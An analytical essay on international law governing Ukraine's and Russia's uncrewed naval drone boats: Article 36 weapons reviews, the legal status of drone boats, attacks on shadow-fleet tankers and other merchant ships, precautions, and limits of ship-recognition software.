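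The cause of the explosion is also in dispute. Militarnyi's *Surface Drone Explodes in Romania’s Port of Constanța* (2026) gives one version in which the boat struck a protective boom, and another in which a bomb disposal team had found a timer. A timer would help explain why all four boats exploded, and would mean that Ukraine had made some provision for lost boats. But self-destruction can make a boat harmless, as the rule requires, only if it happens where nobody is in danger. A timer would detonate the boat wherever it had drifted, even beside an oil terminal.

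The incident, in which Ukraine lost control of four boats at once, also weakens Noone and Bēta's earlier argument that the boats were unlikely to become a lasting hazard because backup communications reduced the risk of losing control. Drifting boats are still far fewer than drifting mines, of which Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey have neutralised more than 150, according to MarineLink's *Romania Destroys Drones Drifting Near Offshore Gas Project* (2026).

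### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts during study and development, so the state should complete this review before the weapon reaches the fleet.

Reviewers have to establish whether the armed forces can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. They also check whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether any treaty or customary rule restricts it. For an explosive boat, that last check includes Hague Convention VIII, so a reviewer would need to know what the boat does if it misses its target or loses its control link.

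Few weapons fail such a review outright. Noone and Bēta give the example of a biological weapon, which spreads to soldiers and civilians alike. A remotely steered boat passes this part of the review fairly easily. Layne concluded that Ukraine could aim one at a chosen warship, based on footage of a boat dodging Russian fire at Sevastopol and on the operator's night-vision camera. A weapon that passes can still be used unlawfully, so a favourable review of the boats would not settle whether what happened on the Sochi waterfront was lawful.

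Layne adds, following Schmitt and Goddard, that reviewers should consider the waters in which the armed forces will use the weapon. In January 2023 this factor favoured Ukraine, because the war had reduced civilian traffic between Odesa and Crimea. The boats have since gone to a resort town and to the Mediterranean, where there are many more civilian vessels to hit by mistake. Article 36 does not expressly require a second review when a weapon moves to busier waters, but a review that considered only the north-western Black Sea would not have covered these circumstances.

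States seldom publish their reviews, and Ukraine has published none for its boats. Noone and Bēta infer that it most likely carried one out, since it otherwise appears to be trying to comply with the law. This inference rests on Ukraine's conduct at sea, and the drifting boats make it less certain. If Ukraine did carry out a review, it either accepted the risk of lost boats or relied on safeguards that did not work well enough.

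Liu sees the guarantee of a review as an advantage of classing the boats as weapons. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a warship's missiles need a review even though the ship itself is not a weapon. The same should be true of a gun on an uncrewed warship and the software that aims it. Classing the boat as a weapon adds a review of the whole boat, including its steering and its behaviour without a communications link.

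### When software changes the weapon

A reviewer can examine a torpedo's fuse and predict fairly well what it will do. Software that has learned to recognise ships from images is harder to assess, because its engineers did not write the rules it uses to tell a corvette from a ferry. *From technology to law* calls this the black box problem. The reviewer has to rely on tests, and good results in daylight against known Russian warships do not show how the software will perform in fog, or against a type of vessel missing from its training images. The reviewer therefore has to answer the same legal question with an error rate under stated conditions.

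Layne asks whether a swarm of boats coordinating an attack without an operator could recognise a hospital ship in the middle of a battle, and whether anyone could call off the attack if a civilian ferry came close. Such tests would need to cover both questions. A reviewer who cannot answer them might still approve the boats for limited use, for example against a naval anchorage with no civilian traffic.

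Updates also make it unclear when a boat needs another review. Liu notes that an AI upgrade can turn a remotely controlled boat into an autonomous weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The hull and the charge may stay the same. Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define how much change makes an old weapon new. A new radio or a repaired engine presumably does not make the boat a new weapon, but software that takes over the choice of target should, because the first review depended on an operator looking at the screen and making that choice.

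It is less clear whether smaller updates require a new review. Suppose engineers retrain the recognition software on new images, and it then identifies patrol ships better but mistakes more tugs for landing craft. The boat is now more dangerous to civilians, even though its function is the same. An update that changes what the boat does when its link fails could also increase the danger, because the boat may no longer become harmless after a miss. Repeating the whole review for every update would be slow in a war where both sides constantly change their boats. A state could instead set limits in the first review, repeat the tests after each update, and make a new legal decision only if the results fall outside those limits. Article 36 does not set out a procedure, so this would be one way to meet the duty.

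### One boat under three classifications

The table shows the legal position of a remotely controlled navy boat that carries a machine gun and an explosive charge and is commanded by a commissioned officer ashore. It covers the boat first as a warship, on the broad reading of Article 29 that accepts a remote crew, then as an auxiliary and as a weapon.

Passage rights have become more important since 2023. Layne wrote that year that they mattered little to Ukraine because its boats had a short range and did not have to cross a foreign territorial sea to reach their targets. A boat's role in a blockade also depends partly on its legal status. A boat classed as a weapon may help to maintain a blockade, but Nasu and Letts doubt that autonomous craft could lawfully maintain one alone unless they can avoid endangering legitimate shipping.

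The rules on targets and precautions are the same in every column. Under the San Remo Manual, they apply to surface ships, submarines and aircraft, and to the use of missiles.

| | Warship | Auxiliary | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from other states in peacetime | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as state property |
| Innocent passage in peacetime | Yes, though some states demand notice or permission | Yes | No |
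| Passage through neutral territorial sea in war | If the neutral state allows it, normally for up to 24 hours | Same as a warship | No right of passage |
| Attack | The boat may attack | Self-defence only | The state may attack with it |
| Visit, search and capture | Yes, but it has no boarding party | No | No |
| Blockade | May enforce it | May only support warships | May be one of the means used |
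| Article 36 review | Its weapons and targeting software | Its weapons and targeting software | The whole boat |
| Duty to become harmless | No special rule | No special rule | Probably after a miss, if built for one-way use; one hour after loss of link is a proposal |
| May the enemy attack it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawful targets | Military objectives only | Military objectives only | Military objectives only |
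| Precautions and proportionality | Required | Required | Required |

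## Which ships may be attacked: warships, merchant ships and oil tankers

The operators of an uncrewed boat may use it to attack only military objectives, whatever the boat's legal status. Under paragraph 40 of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's San Remo Manual, which repeats Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Use" means what the enemy does with the object now, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it later.

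Enemy warships and auxiliaries are military objectives by their status, so Ukraine did not have to show what the corvette *Ivanovets* was doing on the night it sank. The patrol ship *Izumrud* is a slightly harder case because it belonged to the FSB's border service. It was a warship if that service is part of Russia's armed forces. If the service is a police force, the ship was a state vessel, and Ukraine would have to justify the attack by how Russia was using the ship. Guarding the approaches to a naval base would probably be enough, but there is little public reporting on the ship's work in July 2026.

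### When a merchant ship becomes a target

Merchant ships, which Zeith takes to include tankers, bulk carriers, container ships and ferries, are civilian objects until they meet the definition of a military objective. Paragraphs 60 and 67 of the San Remo Manual list conduct that can make a merchant ship a target. The table shows the most that the other side may do in each case. Contraband means goods bound for the enemy that could help it fight.

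| Conduct | Enemy merchant ship | Neutral merchant ship |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade | Capture | Neither capture nor attack |
| Carrying contraband or running a blockade | Capture | Capture |
| Refusing to stop or resisting a search | Attack | Attack after a warning, if there are reasonable grounds to suspect contraband or a breach of blockade |
| Laying mines, serving as an auxiliary, helping enemy intelligence | Attack | Attack |
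| Sailing in convoy with enemy warships | Attack | Attack |
| Carrying weapons that could damage a warship | Attack | Not a ground for attack by itself |
| Carrying military materials | Attack | Attack, with a warning and the crew first in safety where possible |

A ship that refuses to stop may contribute nothing to military action. The drafters' commentary from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law records the view that its refusal still makes it open to attack, even though it is not a military objective in the strict sense. Older naval law required escalation in stages against such a ship, from a signal to a shot across the bow, with sinking as the last resort. An uncrewed boat could follow that sequence if it carried a machine gun, but not if its only weapon were the explosive charge in its bow.

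Navies used to accept that a merchant ship could carry guns for defence. The San Remo Manual dropped the distinction between defensive and offensive guns because an attacker cannot tell them apart. An enemy merchant ship may now be attacked if its weapons could damage a warship, and only light personal weapons and decoys are exempt.

In June 2026 investigative journalists found 12.7-millimetre heavy machine guns behind sandbags on the *Marshal Vasilevskiy*, a gas tanker that belongs to the Russian company Gazprom, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine argues Russia's shadow fleet should be treated as military targets*. Such guns would do little to a frigate, but they could damage an uncrewed boat. A Ukrainian Sargan-3000 sank a Russian one with a weapon of the same calibre that September. A government that defines warships broadly enough to include uncrewed boats therefore also makes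 more armed merchant ships targetable, because machine guns like these could then damage a warship.

The convoy rule could affect Russia's shadow fleet, the ageing tankers and other ships that carry Russian exports under obscure ownership and flags of convenience to avoid sanctions. The shipbroker Clarksons counts about 1,800 of these ships, including roughly 1,500 oil tankers. Braw (2026) reports in *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* that Russian warships have begun to escort some shadow fleet ships through the English Channel and the Baltic. An escort may discourage European authorities from boarding a tanker, but it also gives Ukraine a recognised ground for attacking the tanker while it is in the convoy.

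### Does Additional Protocol I govern fighting at sea?

Under Article 49(3) of Additional Protocol I, the Protocol's targeting rules cover sea warfare that may affect civilians or civilian objects "on land", and all attacks from the sea against objectives on land. They do not otherwise change the law of war at sea. The rules therefore cover the SBU's attacks on the Crimean Bridge and an attack in a harbour that may hurt people on the quay. They do not cover an attack on a tanker far from shore that has no effect on land.

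At the conference that drafted the Protocol between 1974 and 1977, several delegations wanted to delete "on land" so that the rules would protect crews and passengers too. The main naval powers insisted on keeping the words because they thought a separate body of law governed blockades and attacks on merchant ships.

Lawyers soon disagreed about what the compromise meant. Elmar Rauch argued in the 1980s that "sea warfare" included action against trade, because blockades had harmed civilians ashore far more than naval guns had. On this reading, the Protocol would govern an attack on a tanker supplying Crimea if the attack left people there without fuel. Henri Meyrowitz replied that one sentence could not overturn naval custom that the delegates had meant to preserve. He allowed for exceptional cases, such as an attack on a large tanker that would harm people on the nearby coast.

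The dispute now matters less for the definition itself, which the San Remo Manual adopted for the sea anyway. In *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* (Articles of War, Lieber Institute, 2026), W. Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army officer who teaches law at West Point, treats the definition as custom that binds every state. But because Article 49(3) preserves the older law, a government can still argue that naval custom allows more than the Protocol does. Most lawyers accept this for the rule on ships that refuse to stop, but the American view on objects that sustain a war economy is far more contested.

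### When the flag misleads

Under paragraphs 112 and 113 of the San Remo Manual, an enemy flag is conclusive evidence that a merchant ship is an enemy ship. A neutral flag is only initial evidence that a ship is neutral, and registration, ownership, charter or other facts can show that it has "enemy character".

The San Remo drafters disagreed about how far a commander should look beyond a ship's neutral flag to establish who controls it. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's commentary, one group pointed out that enemy nationals or governments controlled many ships under flags of convenience. The other group answered that a commander at sea cannot investigate a ship's finances, whereas a prize court can. The second view largely prevailed, so a commander starts from the flag, uses intelligence to decide whether there is reason for suspicion, and sends people aboard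 to check.

On 12 August 2023, Russia's *Vasily Bykov* stopped the *Sukru Okan*, a Turkish-owned freighter under the flag of Palau that was bound for the Ukrainian port of Izmail. The Russians reportedly fired warning shots and landed a boarding party by helicopter, then searched for contraband and let the ship go. Ukraine called it piracy. Two American military lawyers, John Tramazzo and Ian Santicola, concluded in *Russia's Interdiction of Neutral Merchant Vessels and the Law of the Sea* (Articles of War, 2023) that the search was apparently lawful.

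They also list the facts that most states accept as proof of enemy character. A neutral-flagged ship has enemy character if, for example, enemy nationals own it, the enemy government charters it or employs it exclusively, or it has no right to fly its flag. The flag test matters for shadow-fleet tankers, which change flags often. One of the tankers in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia-linked tankers attacked near Türkiye*, the *James II*, flew Palau's flag until May 2026 and then had no confirmed flag. Such a ship has lost the initial evidence of neutrality, but that does not prove that it works for Russia.

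### *Kairos* and *Virat*

SBU Sea Baby boats attacked the tankers *Kairos* and *Virat* in the Black Sea on 28 November 2025. Heintschel von Heinegg's analysis for the Lieber Institute gives the date as 28 October, which is surely a slip. Naval News' *Ukraine Strikes Russian Shadow Fleet Tankers in Black Sea* (2025) and Prospect's *Ukraine's Black Sea gamble* both give November. Writing in Lloyd's List shortly after the attack, David Osler's *It's never OK to take out tankers* dated it to "last Friday", which fits 28 November but not 28 October, a Tuesday.

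Both ships flew the Gambian flag and were sailing empty to Novorossiysk to load oil. The *Kairos* caught fire 28 nautical miles off the Turkish coast, outside Turkey's territorial sea, and could not continue. The *Virat* suffered damage near its engine room. Nobody reported deaths or injuries. RUSI counts at least seven unexplained explosions on tankers linked to Russia during 2025, but in this case the SBU claimed responsibility.

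Heintschel von Heinegg first asks whether the tankers were neutral. He sees "good reasons to assume" that the Russian government chartered or exclusively employed them, which would make them enemy ships despite the Gambian flag. His evidence, their presumed place in the shadow fleet, is rather thin. Their registered owners were small companies in China and Hong Kong. A private trader can hire a tanker to carry Russian oil to India without the Russian government employing the ship, and a sanctions listing does not show who gives the captain orders. Ukraine may have had better evidence, but it has not published any.

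If the tankers were enemy ships, Ukraine could have captured them anywhere outside neutral waters. Their being empty would not have mattered, because an enemy merchant ship may be captured regardless of its cargo. If they were neutral, Ukraine had little ground even to capture them. An empty tanker carries no contraband, and oil leaving Russia is not contraband because it is moving away from the enemy.

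Ukraine did not capture either ship, and Heintschel von Heinegg thinks it was probably unable to. In exceptional cases, prize law allows a navy to destroy a merchant ship that it cannot bring into port. But under the 1936 protocol on submarine warfare, which both the San Remo and Newport manuals follow, the attacker must first put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists. A prize court later needs the papers to decide whether the navy was entitled to take the ship.

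A Sea Baby with an explosive charge cannot meet this condition. It has no boarding party to collect the ship's papers and no room for a tanker's crew. The operator might order the crew into their lifeboats by radio, but under the 1936 protocol lifeboats count as a place of safety only if land or another ship is close enough to keep the crew safe in the prevailing weather. The SBU apparently did not try this. Heintschel von Heinegg therefore concludes that prize law could not justify the attacks.

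Submarines had the same difficulty. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's commentary, some San Remo drafters thought the 1936 rule had failed because it did not account for how unequal navies were. In the Second World War, Britain had the surface fleet to capture ships, and Germany did not. Ukraine has lost most of its warships and is in a similar position to Germany's. That explains why it uses uncrewed boats against tankers, but the manuals make no exception for a navy too weak to capture ships.

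Heintschel von Heinegg doubts that the tankers were military objectives under the ordinary definition, because any contribution they made to Russian military action was indirect. He considers them lawful targets only under the broader American theory that an attacker may also strike objects that sustain the enemy's war effort.

### Oil money as a military target

The dispute over "war-sustaining" objects is about what counts as military action. A tanker bringing diesel to an army contributes directly to military action. An export tanker brings in money that the government may later spend on weapons. The United States includes an enemy's war-sustaining capability in "military action", so in its view the export tanker can be a target too.

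In 1989, the experts drafting the San Remo Manual disagreed over their rapporteur's proposal to allow attacks on enemy merchant ships that formed part of the "war-fighting or war-sustaining effort". Supporters cited state practice, including the Iran–Iraq war, and said that attacks on exports could bring a real military advantage in a long war. Opponents replied that governments in the world wars had defended such attacks as reprisals, which meant they thought the attacks were otherwise illegal. They added that Iran and Iraq had ignored the law, and that Britain and Argentina had left each other's merchant shipping alone in 1982 although they could have attacked it.

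The group rejected the phrase as too broad and chose "effective contribution to military action" instead. Even the phrase's supporters had distinguished tankers that supply enemy forces, which everyone in the debate could treat as targets, from ships that serve the export economy. The *Kairos* and *Virat* belong to the second kind, so the San Remo drafters considered ships like these and declined to allow attacks on them.

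Biggerstaff explains that the United States does not treat everything that earns revenue as a target, so its position is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. Each further link between an object and the fighting makes the military advantage of attacking it less certain. But Biggerstaff argues that an attacker can sometimes "follow the money" from an export to military operations, and that this becomes easier the more the enemy depends on one source of income. The head of the SBU has said that oil extraction and refining make up about 90 percent of Russia's defence budget. However, Biggerstaff thinks a Ukrainian attack on a facility solely for its importance to the Russian economy would probably fall outside the accepted definition.

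Biggerstaff's argument is about refineries and export terminals on land, and it is harder to apply to a single ship. Russia can hire another tanker more easily than it can rebuild a port. If losing a cargo reduces its income, it can cut pensions or borrow before it buys fewer missiles. The SBU's budget figure therefore doesn't show that disabling the *Virat* would have any definite effect on the fighting. Accepting the theory for tankers in general would also expose some 1,500 ships and their civilian crews to attack without warning. The law already allows states to wage economic warfare at sea by capturing the ships.

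Practising lawyers disagree as well. Two shipping lawyers told Osler that Ukraine might have an arguable case if the attack furthered a war aim. Osler objected mainly on moral grounds, because the tankers were private property with civilian crews. He attributed the lack of casualties to luck.

### Other states' silence

Heintschel von Heinegg says the war-sustaining theory is not settled law, but thinks the war may be changing that. He names Hungary's prime minister and a Kazakh representative as critics of Ukraine's attacks on oil exports, and suggests that the silence of many other governments may be tacit approval. In customary law, silence can count as acceptance, but only if a government had reason to react and was free to do so.

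He published this on 8 December 2025, only ten days after the attack on the tankers, which is a short time for the law to change. States were also less silent than he suggests. *Yesterday's War*, an essay on the shadow fleet, reports that President Erdoğan of Turkey, the coastal state nearest the *Kairos*, publicly condemned the attacks. Russia also protested, and its objection should not be discounted merely because it is the enemy.

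Governments' silence about earlier strikes on land is even weaker evidence that they accept the war-sustaining theory. A refinery may be a military objective because it makes fuel for tanks and aircraft, so a government can accept an attack on one without accepting the theory. Many governments also support Ukraine and have political reasons not to criticise it. Heintschel von Heinegg himself limits the apparent acceptance to "the context of the Russian war of aggression". But the law of naval warfare gives both sides the same rights, so a rule that helps only the victim of aggression cannot be part of it.

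Later reactions have not clarified the position much. On 13 July 2026 the secretary-general of the IMO (2026) condemned "all unwarranted attacks on civilian merchant vessels". The word "unwarranted" implies that some attacks could be lawful, and the secretary-general does not speak for any state. Eleven days later, the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Advisory for Singapore-Registered Ships Operating in the Black Sea* (2026) warned ships about the danger without saying who had broken the law. Singapore's response is hard to read as consent, since a government with ships in the area may care more about keeping them safe than about arguing over Article 52.

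### Ukraine's letter and Russia's charge of terrorism

Ukraine came close to adopting the war-sustaining theory in a letter to the IMO dated 26 June 2026. In it, Deputy Prime Minister Oleksii Kuleba answered a Russian complaint about a March attack on the gas tanker *Arctic Metagaz* in the Mediterranean, which Russia called terrorism. According to USM's *Ukraine stated at the IMO*, Russia said the ship had caught fire, drifted out of control and been abandoned by its crew.

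Kuleba wrote that oil and gas carriers were "critical to the generation of budget revenues" and to Russia's ability to continue the war. He said that "legitimate questions" arose as to whether their voyages were only ordinary commerce. Some headlines reported this as a statement that the ships were legitimate targets, which goes further than the quoted parts of his letter. The Lloyd's List headline, *Ukraine signals shadow fleet ships could be military targets*, is closer to what he wrote. Kuleba's cautious wording lets Ukraine deter shipowners without committing itself to a rule that Russia could use against it.

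Kuleba also asked the IMO's members to warn shipping companies, particularly those whose ships call at closed ports in occupied territory, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Issues New Warning in Letter to the IMO for Ships* (2026). The warning may help Ukraine show that neutral ships had a chance to change their route, as paragraph 67 of the San Remo Manual requires before certain attacks, but it cannot make a ship a military objective.

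In July, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, again used the word "terrorism" and said Ukraine's attacks went "beyond even piracy". Neither label fits well. Piracy means violence for private ends, and a state carried out these attacks. The law of armed conflict prohibits violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians, but Ukraine says its purpose is to cut Russia's fuel supplies and revenue. The more precise accusation would be that Ukraine deliberately attacked civilian objects, and whether it did depends on what each ship was doing.

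### The summer campaign of 2026

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces claimed to have hit 116 Russian ships in the first nine days of Operation Molochka, a campaign that began on 6 July (Schuler, *Ukraine Claims 116 Russian Ships Hit in Nine Days*, 2026). TWZ's *Ukraine claims scores of Russian ships struck in Sea of Azov* (2026) identifies one of the campaign's main units as a brigade that flies aerial strike drones. The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine wins first reported naval drone‑on‑drone battle in the Black Sea* gives a similar figure, over 100 Russian vessels hit during the summer, but wrongly credits Ukraine's uncrewed boats.

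By 8 August, Ukraine claimed to have struck 218 Russian-linked vessels, 134 in the Sea of Azov and 84 in the Black Sea, according to Terajima (2026), in *Ukraine says it struck 12 Russian shadow fleet vessels in Black Sea*. These are reported hits, and the damage varies from ship to ship, according to Defence Matters' *Ukraine Says Drone Campaign Has Struck 218 Russian-Linked Vessels*. *Ukraine war situation update* (2026), by ACLED, a group that records political violence, put the number above 100 by 13 July and noted that an attack on 10 July killed a tanker crew member. Nobody has independently confirmed each hit.

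Using aerial drones does not change which ships Ukraine may attack. Many of these targets were easier to justify than the *Kairos*. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, describes most of the ships hit in the first nine days as small tankers carrying fuel and chemicals to occupied Crimea and to terminals on the Black Sea. A ship supplying Russian forces in Crimea contributes directly to military action. After Ukrainian strikes in June, the Russian authorities there stopped selling fuel to individuals and businesses and reserved it for government agencies that kept the peninsula running and secure. This makes a given cargo more likely to have been for the military, though such agencies may also run hospitals and waterworks.

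Other ships on the list need their own justification. Ukraine also reported hitting ferries, tugs and dry cargo ships, and its commander said the Kerch ferry crossing had lost 75 percent of its capacity, according to OSW (2026). A ferry carrying army trucks can be a target, but one carrying only civilian passengers is exempt from attack. About a quarter of Russia's grain exports pass through the Sea of Azov. Unless it was also doing something military, a ship carrying that grain could be a target only under the war-sustaining theory.

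The Unmanned Systems Forces said they wanted both to reduce Russia's oil income and to stop fuel from reaching its troops. A Ukrainian military source denied that civilian cargoes were among the targets. Since Ukraine has not named the ships, outsiders cannot tell how many it attacked for each reason. ACLED notes that Russia has used shadow-fleet ships to carry troops and gather intelligence, but it could not establish whether any of the ships hit in July had done so.

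### Russia's attacks on merchant ships

Russia has attacked merchant shipping since the start of the invasion. On 25 February 2022 its warships shelled the *Millennial Spirit*, a Moldovan-flagged tanker with about a dozen crew, just outside Ukraine's territorial sea off Odesa, according to Articles of War's *Oil Tankers as “Environmental Time Bombs,” or Not*. In his letter, Kuleba reported 59 Russian attacks on commercial ships in the first half of 2026, 24 of them in April. The Kyiv Independent gives 59 as the total since 2022, but Kuleba wrote that 206 ships had been damaged over the whole war. AgroPortal (2026) reported that the Ukrainian government had raised that figure to 262 by mid-August.

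These are Ukrainian figures, and they include ships in port. If Russia aimed at a military cargo on the quay and damaged a freighter beside it, the legal question would be whether the expected harm was excessive. A direct attack on the freighter would need one of the grounds in paragraph 60 or 67. *Russia-Ukraine War at Sea*, published by Articles of War, explains that Russia cannot treat every ship bound for Odesa as a blockade runner, because its exclusion zones do not amount to a declared blockade. Even with a blockade, Russia could attack a ship only if it clearly resisted after a warning.

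On 22 June 2026 a Russian strike killed the cook of the *Victress*, a Panamanian-flagged ship that was bringing steel from Turkey to the Ukrainian port of Chornomorsk. Steel can be contraband, so Russia might have been entitled to stop the ship and seize the cargo. To attack the ship without warning, Russia would need to show at least that the steel made an effective contribution to Ukrainian military action.

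The next day Russia hit the *Helga*, a German-owned bulk carrier on its way to Chornomorsk to load 25,000 tonnes of corn. Like the *Kairos*, it was a merchant ship sailing to pick up an export that would earn money for a country at war. Ukraine condemned this attack in the same letter in which it questioned whether Russian tankers were still civilian. Ukraine could point out that oil pays for far more of Russia's war than one cargo of corn pays for its own, but if export income is enough to make an empty tanker a target, Russia can make the same kind of argument about ships carrying Ukrainian grain.

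## Telling targets from protected ships: precautions and proportionality

Knowing which kinds of ship are military objectives doesn't tell an operator whether the grey shape on the screen is one of them. The San Remo Manual, from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, deals with this problem in paragraph 46. Its precautions bind "those who plan, decide upon or execute an attack". For an uncrewed boat, that means the staff who choose the target area, the commander who approves the mission and the operator who steers. They must:

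- gather what information they can on whether civilian ships or other protected objects are in the area
- do everything feasible to make sure that they attack only military objectives
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or keep it as small as possible
- not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and call the attack off as soon as such harm becomes apparent.

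Article 57 of Additional Protocol I contains the same duties in more detail. It also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack on learning that the target is not military or has special protection. If a boat is two minutes from a patrol ship and a ferry crosses its path, the operator has to reconsider the attack, even if the plan was lawful an hour earlier. Cancelling the attack is possible only if the operator can still turn the boat away, which is not always the case.

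Neither text requires a particular degree of certainty, but the San Remo Manual requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a normally exempt vessel is not helping the enemy's military action. Paragraph 42 also bans methods of warfare that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. An attacker who releases a boat into busy waters to strike whatever looks military may therefore break the law even if the boat happens to hit a warship.

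### Feasible or reasonable precautions

Article 57's general rules require attackers to take all "feasible" precautions, but its fourth paragraph, on operations at sea or in the air, requires all "reasonable" ones. Kraska (2025), in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea*, regards this as a real difference. He takes "feasible" to mean every precaution the attacker can take consistently with military necessity, and "reasonable" to mean only the ordinary care of a responsible person. The Newport Manual, which Kraska co-wrote, adopts the lower standard, and he thinks the San Remo Manual was wrong to apply the higher one at sea. The justification is that fighting at sea puts fewer civilians at risk than fighting on land.

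The ICRC rejects a more lenient standard for the sea, according to Zeith, and several states also rejected one in consultations under the Global IHL Initiative. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol found "reasonable" slightly less demanding than "feasible" but called the difference tenuous. Kraska also reports that the United States has described feasible precautions as reasonable ones consistent with the mission and with acceptable risk to its own forces. If so, the two words mean nearly the same thing.

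The choice between "feasible" and "reasonable" precautions will seldom decide whether an attack by an uncrewed boat was lawful. If the boat has a working camera, looking at the ship before hitting it is both feasible and reasonable. The standards could differ on whether a commander must first send an aerial drone to inspect a ship far from shore, since that takes time and may give away the attack. Even then, the usual understanding of "feasible" allows for military considerations. Kraska also accepts the higher "feasible" standard for attacks on targets on land.

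Kraska gives four examples of reasonable precautions: warning a suspicious vessel by radio or visual signal, declaring a zone to keep vessels away, boarding before using force, and postponing or aborting an attack when civilian or neutral craft appear. An uncrewed boat has no boarding party, and a warning would often defeat an attack on a warship, which a navy may lawfully attack by surprise. Aborting suits a remotely steered boat best. The operator is in no danger and loses little by letting a doubtful target go, whereas a warship's crew might fear that the doubtful ship will fire first.

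### Ships that are exempt from attack

Some enemy vessels are exempt from attack because of the work they do. Paragraph 47 of the San Remo Manual lists:

- hospital ships, small coastal rescue craft and other medical transports
- vessels with a safe conduct that both sides have agreed, such as those carrying prisoners of war or relief supplies
- vessels carrying cultural property under special protection
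- passenger vessels while they carry only civilian passengers
- vessels on religious, philanthropic or non-military scientific missions
- small coastal fishing vessels and small boats in local trade
- vessels designed or adapted only for dealing with pollution
- vessels that have surrendered, and lifeboats and life rafts.

The exemption lasts only while the vessel is innocently doing its normal work, submits to identification and inspection, and obeys orders to stop or move out of the way. If it breaks one of these conditions, paragraph 52 allows the enemy to attack it only if diverting or capturing it is not feasible, there is no other way to control it, the breach is serious enough to make it a military objective, and the civilian harm would not be disproportionate. A hospital ship also has a right to a warning and, where appropriate, time to comply.

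These conditions are hard to apply to a navy that fights mainly with explosive boats, because such boats can't capture anything. It makes more sense to ask what all the navy's available forces could have done, not just the boats. They might have sent a helicopter or a patrol boat, or ordered the ship by radio to change course. If only the boats counted, the navy could argue that capture was never feasible, and the condition would protect nobody.

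The two manuals disagree on part of the list. The San Remo Manual includes pollution-response vessels, but the Newport Manual omits them. Heintschel von Heinegg, writing for the Lieber Institute, considers that category new law without support in custom. Fink (2025) finds that the manuals also differ on attacks against passenger vessels and on arming hospital ships.

Hospital ships should be the easiest of these vessels to recognise. The Second Geneva Convention requires white hulls with large dark red crosses, and the state must send the other side each ship's name and description at least ten days before using it. Engineers could put those descriptions into an uncrewed boat's software. Most of the other categories have no comparable markings or notice. The same ferry may carry passengers one day and soldiers the next, and a coastal fishing boat looks the same whether its crew is hauling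 nets or laying mines.

### What an attacker can see at sea

In some ways identification is easier at sea than on land. Open water has no buildings to hide behind, and usually far fewer objects are in view than in a street. Many warships have masts, guns and hull shapes that no freighter has. An attacker also has to identify only the ship, not each person aboard.

But the sea is much busier near ports and along shipping routes. Smit and Thynne report about 109,000 merchant vessels of at least 100 gross tons and between 4.6 and 4.9 million fishing vessels worldwide. Zeith sees a high risk of mistaking civilians for military targets in crowded waters, where fishing, commercial and naval vessels mix and distant commanders have incomplete information.

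Tracking signals are of limited help in identifying targets. Larger vessels and passenger ships must carry a transponder that broadcasts their name, type and position, but small craft need not. Crews enter the name and vessel type by hand, so mistakes are common, and some ships broadcast false data. A vessel that is not broadcasting may be a warship, a smuggler or a fishing boat that never had a transponder. The lack of a signal alone is therefore weak evidence that a vessel is military, especially in a war where merchant ships have reason to hide from attack.

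A ship's shape can also mislead. Navies build support ships on merchant hulls, and the Russian landing ships that crossed the Kerch Strait with civilian traffic in 2023 still looked like warships. At night the operator may depend on an infrared camera, which shows heat. According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), ripples, clouds and wakes easily cause software to miss ships or detect ones that are not there, and small ships have faint outlines in images taken from a distance.

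The boat's low height limits the view further. A camera half a metre above the water, roughly the height of a Magura V5, has a horizon about 2.5 kilometres away, although the upper parts of a tall ship are visible from farther away. At 80 kilometres an hour, the reported speed of Ukraine's early boats, the boat covers that distance in less than two minutes. The operator has to identify the ship in that time, unless an aerial drone or earlier intelligence has already identified it.

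### Tests of ship-recognition software

Neither side in the Black Sea appears to have published error rates for its boats' software. Public research on related tasks, mostly using images of civilian ships, gives some idea of where such software makes mistakes.

One weakness is the images used to train the software. *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (2024) compared the image collections that researchers use for uncrewed boats and sorted their labels into 29 kinds of object. Most collections label a vessel only as a ship or boat, and few label naval vessels. Software trained on them learns to avoid collisions, which requires recognizing ships but not identifying whose they are.

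Telling types of ship apart is harder than finding ships. *A Dual-Polarization Information Guided Network for SAR Ship Classification* (2022) tested software on satellite radar images of civilian vessels. The best method was correct about 81 percent of the time when choosing among three types, and about 59 percent of the time with six. In the published results for three types, the software labelled 76 ships as tankers, but 22 of them were bulk carriers or container ships. In the six-type test, it did better with fishing vessels, recognising 22 out of 25. These figures are four years old and come from radar, so they are a poor guide to what a camera with current software can do, but they show how quickly accuracy can fall when software has to distinguish more types of ship.

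The most specific identification task is to name the model of ship in a picture. In *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,214 labelled examples of 106 ship classes seen from above, an average of about 49 per class. Existing methods designed to distinguish between similar models did worse on this collection than the simpler detectors they were built on. The researchers improved the results by also teaching the software each model's structural features and the family it belongs to. Their images are closer to a scouting drone's view than to a boat's view at water level, but the shortage of examples would affect both. A navy can photograph its own ships as often as it likes, but it may have few pictures of a rare enemy vessel or of the civilian ship that most resembles it.

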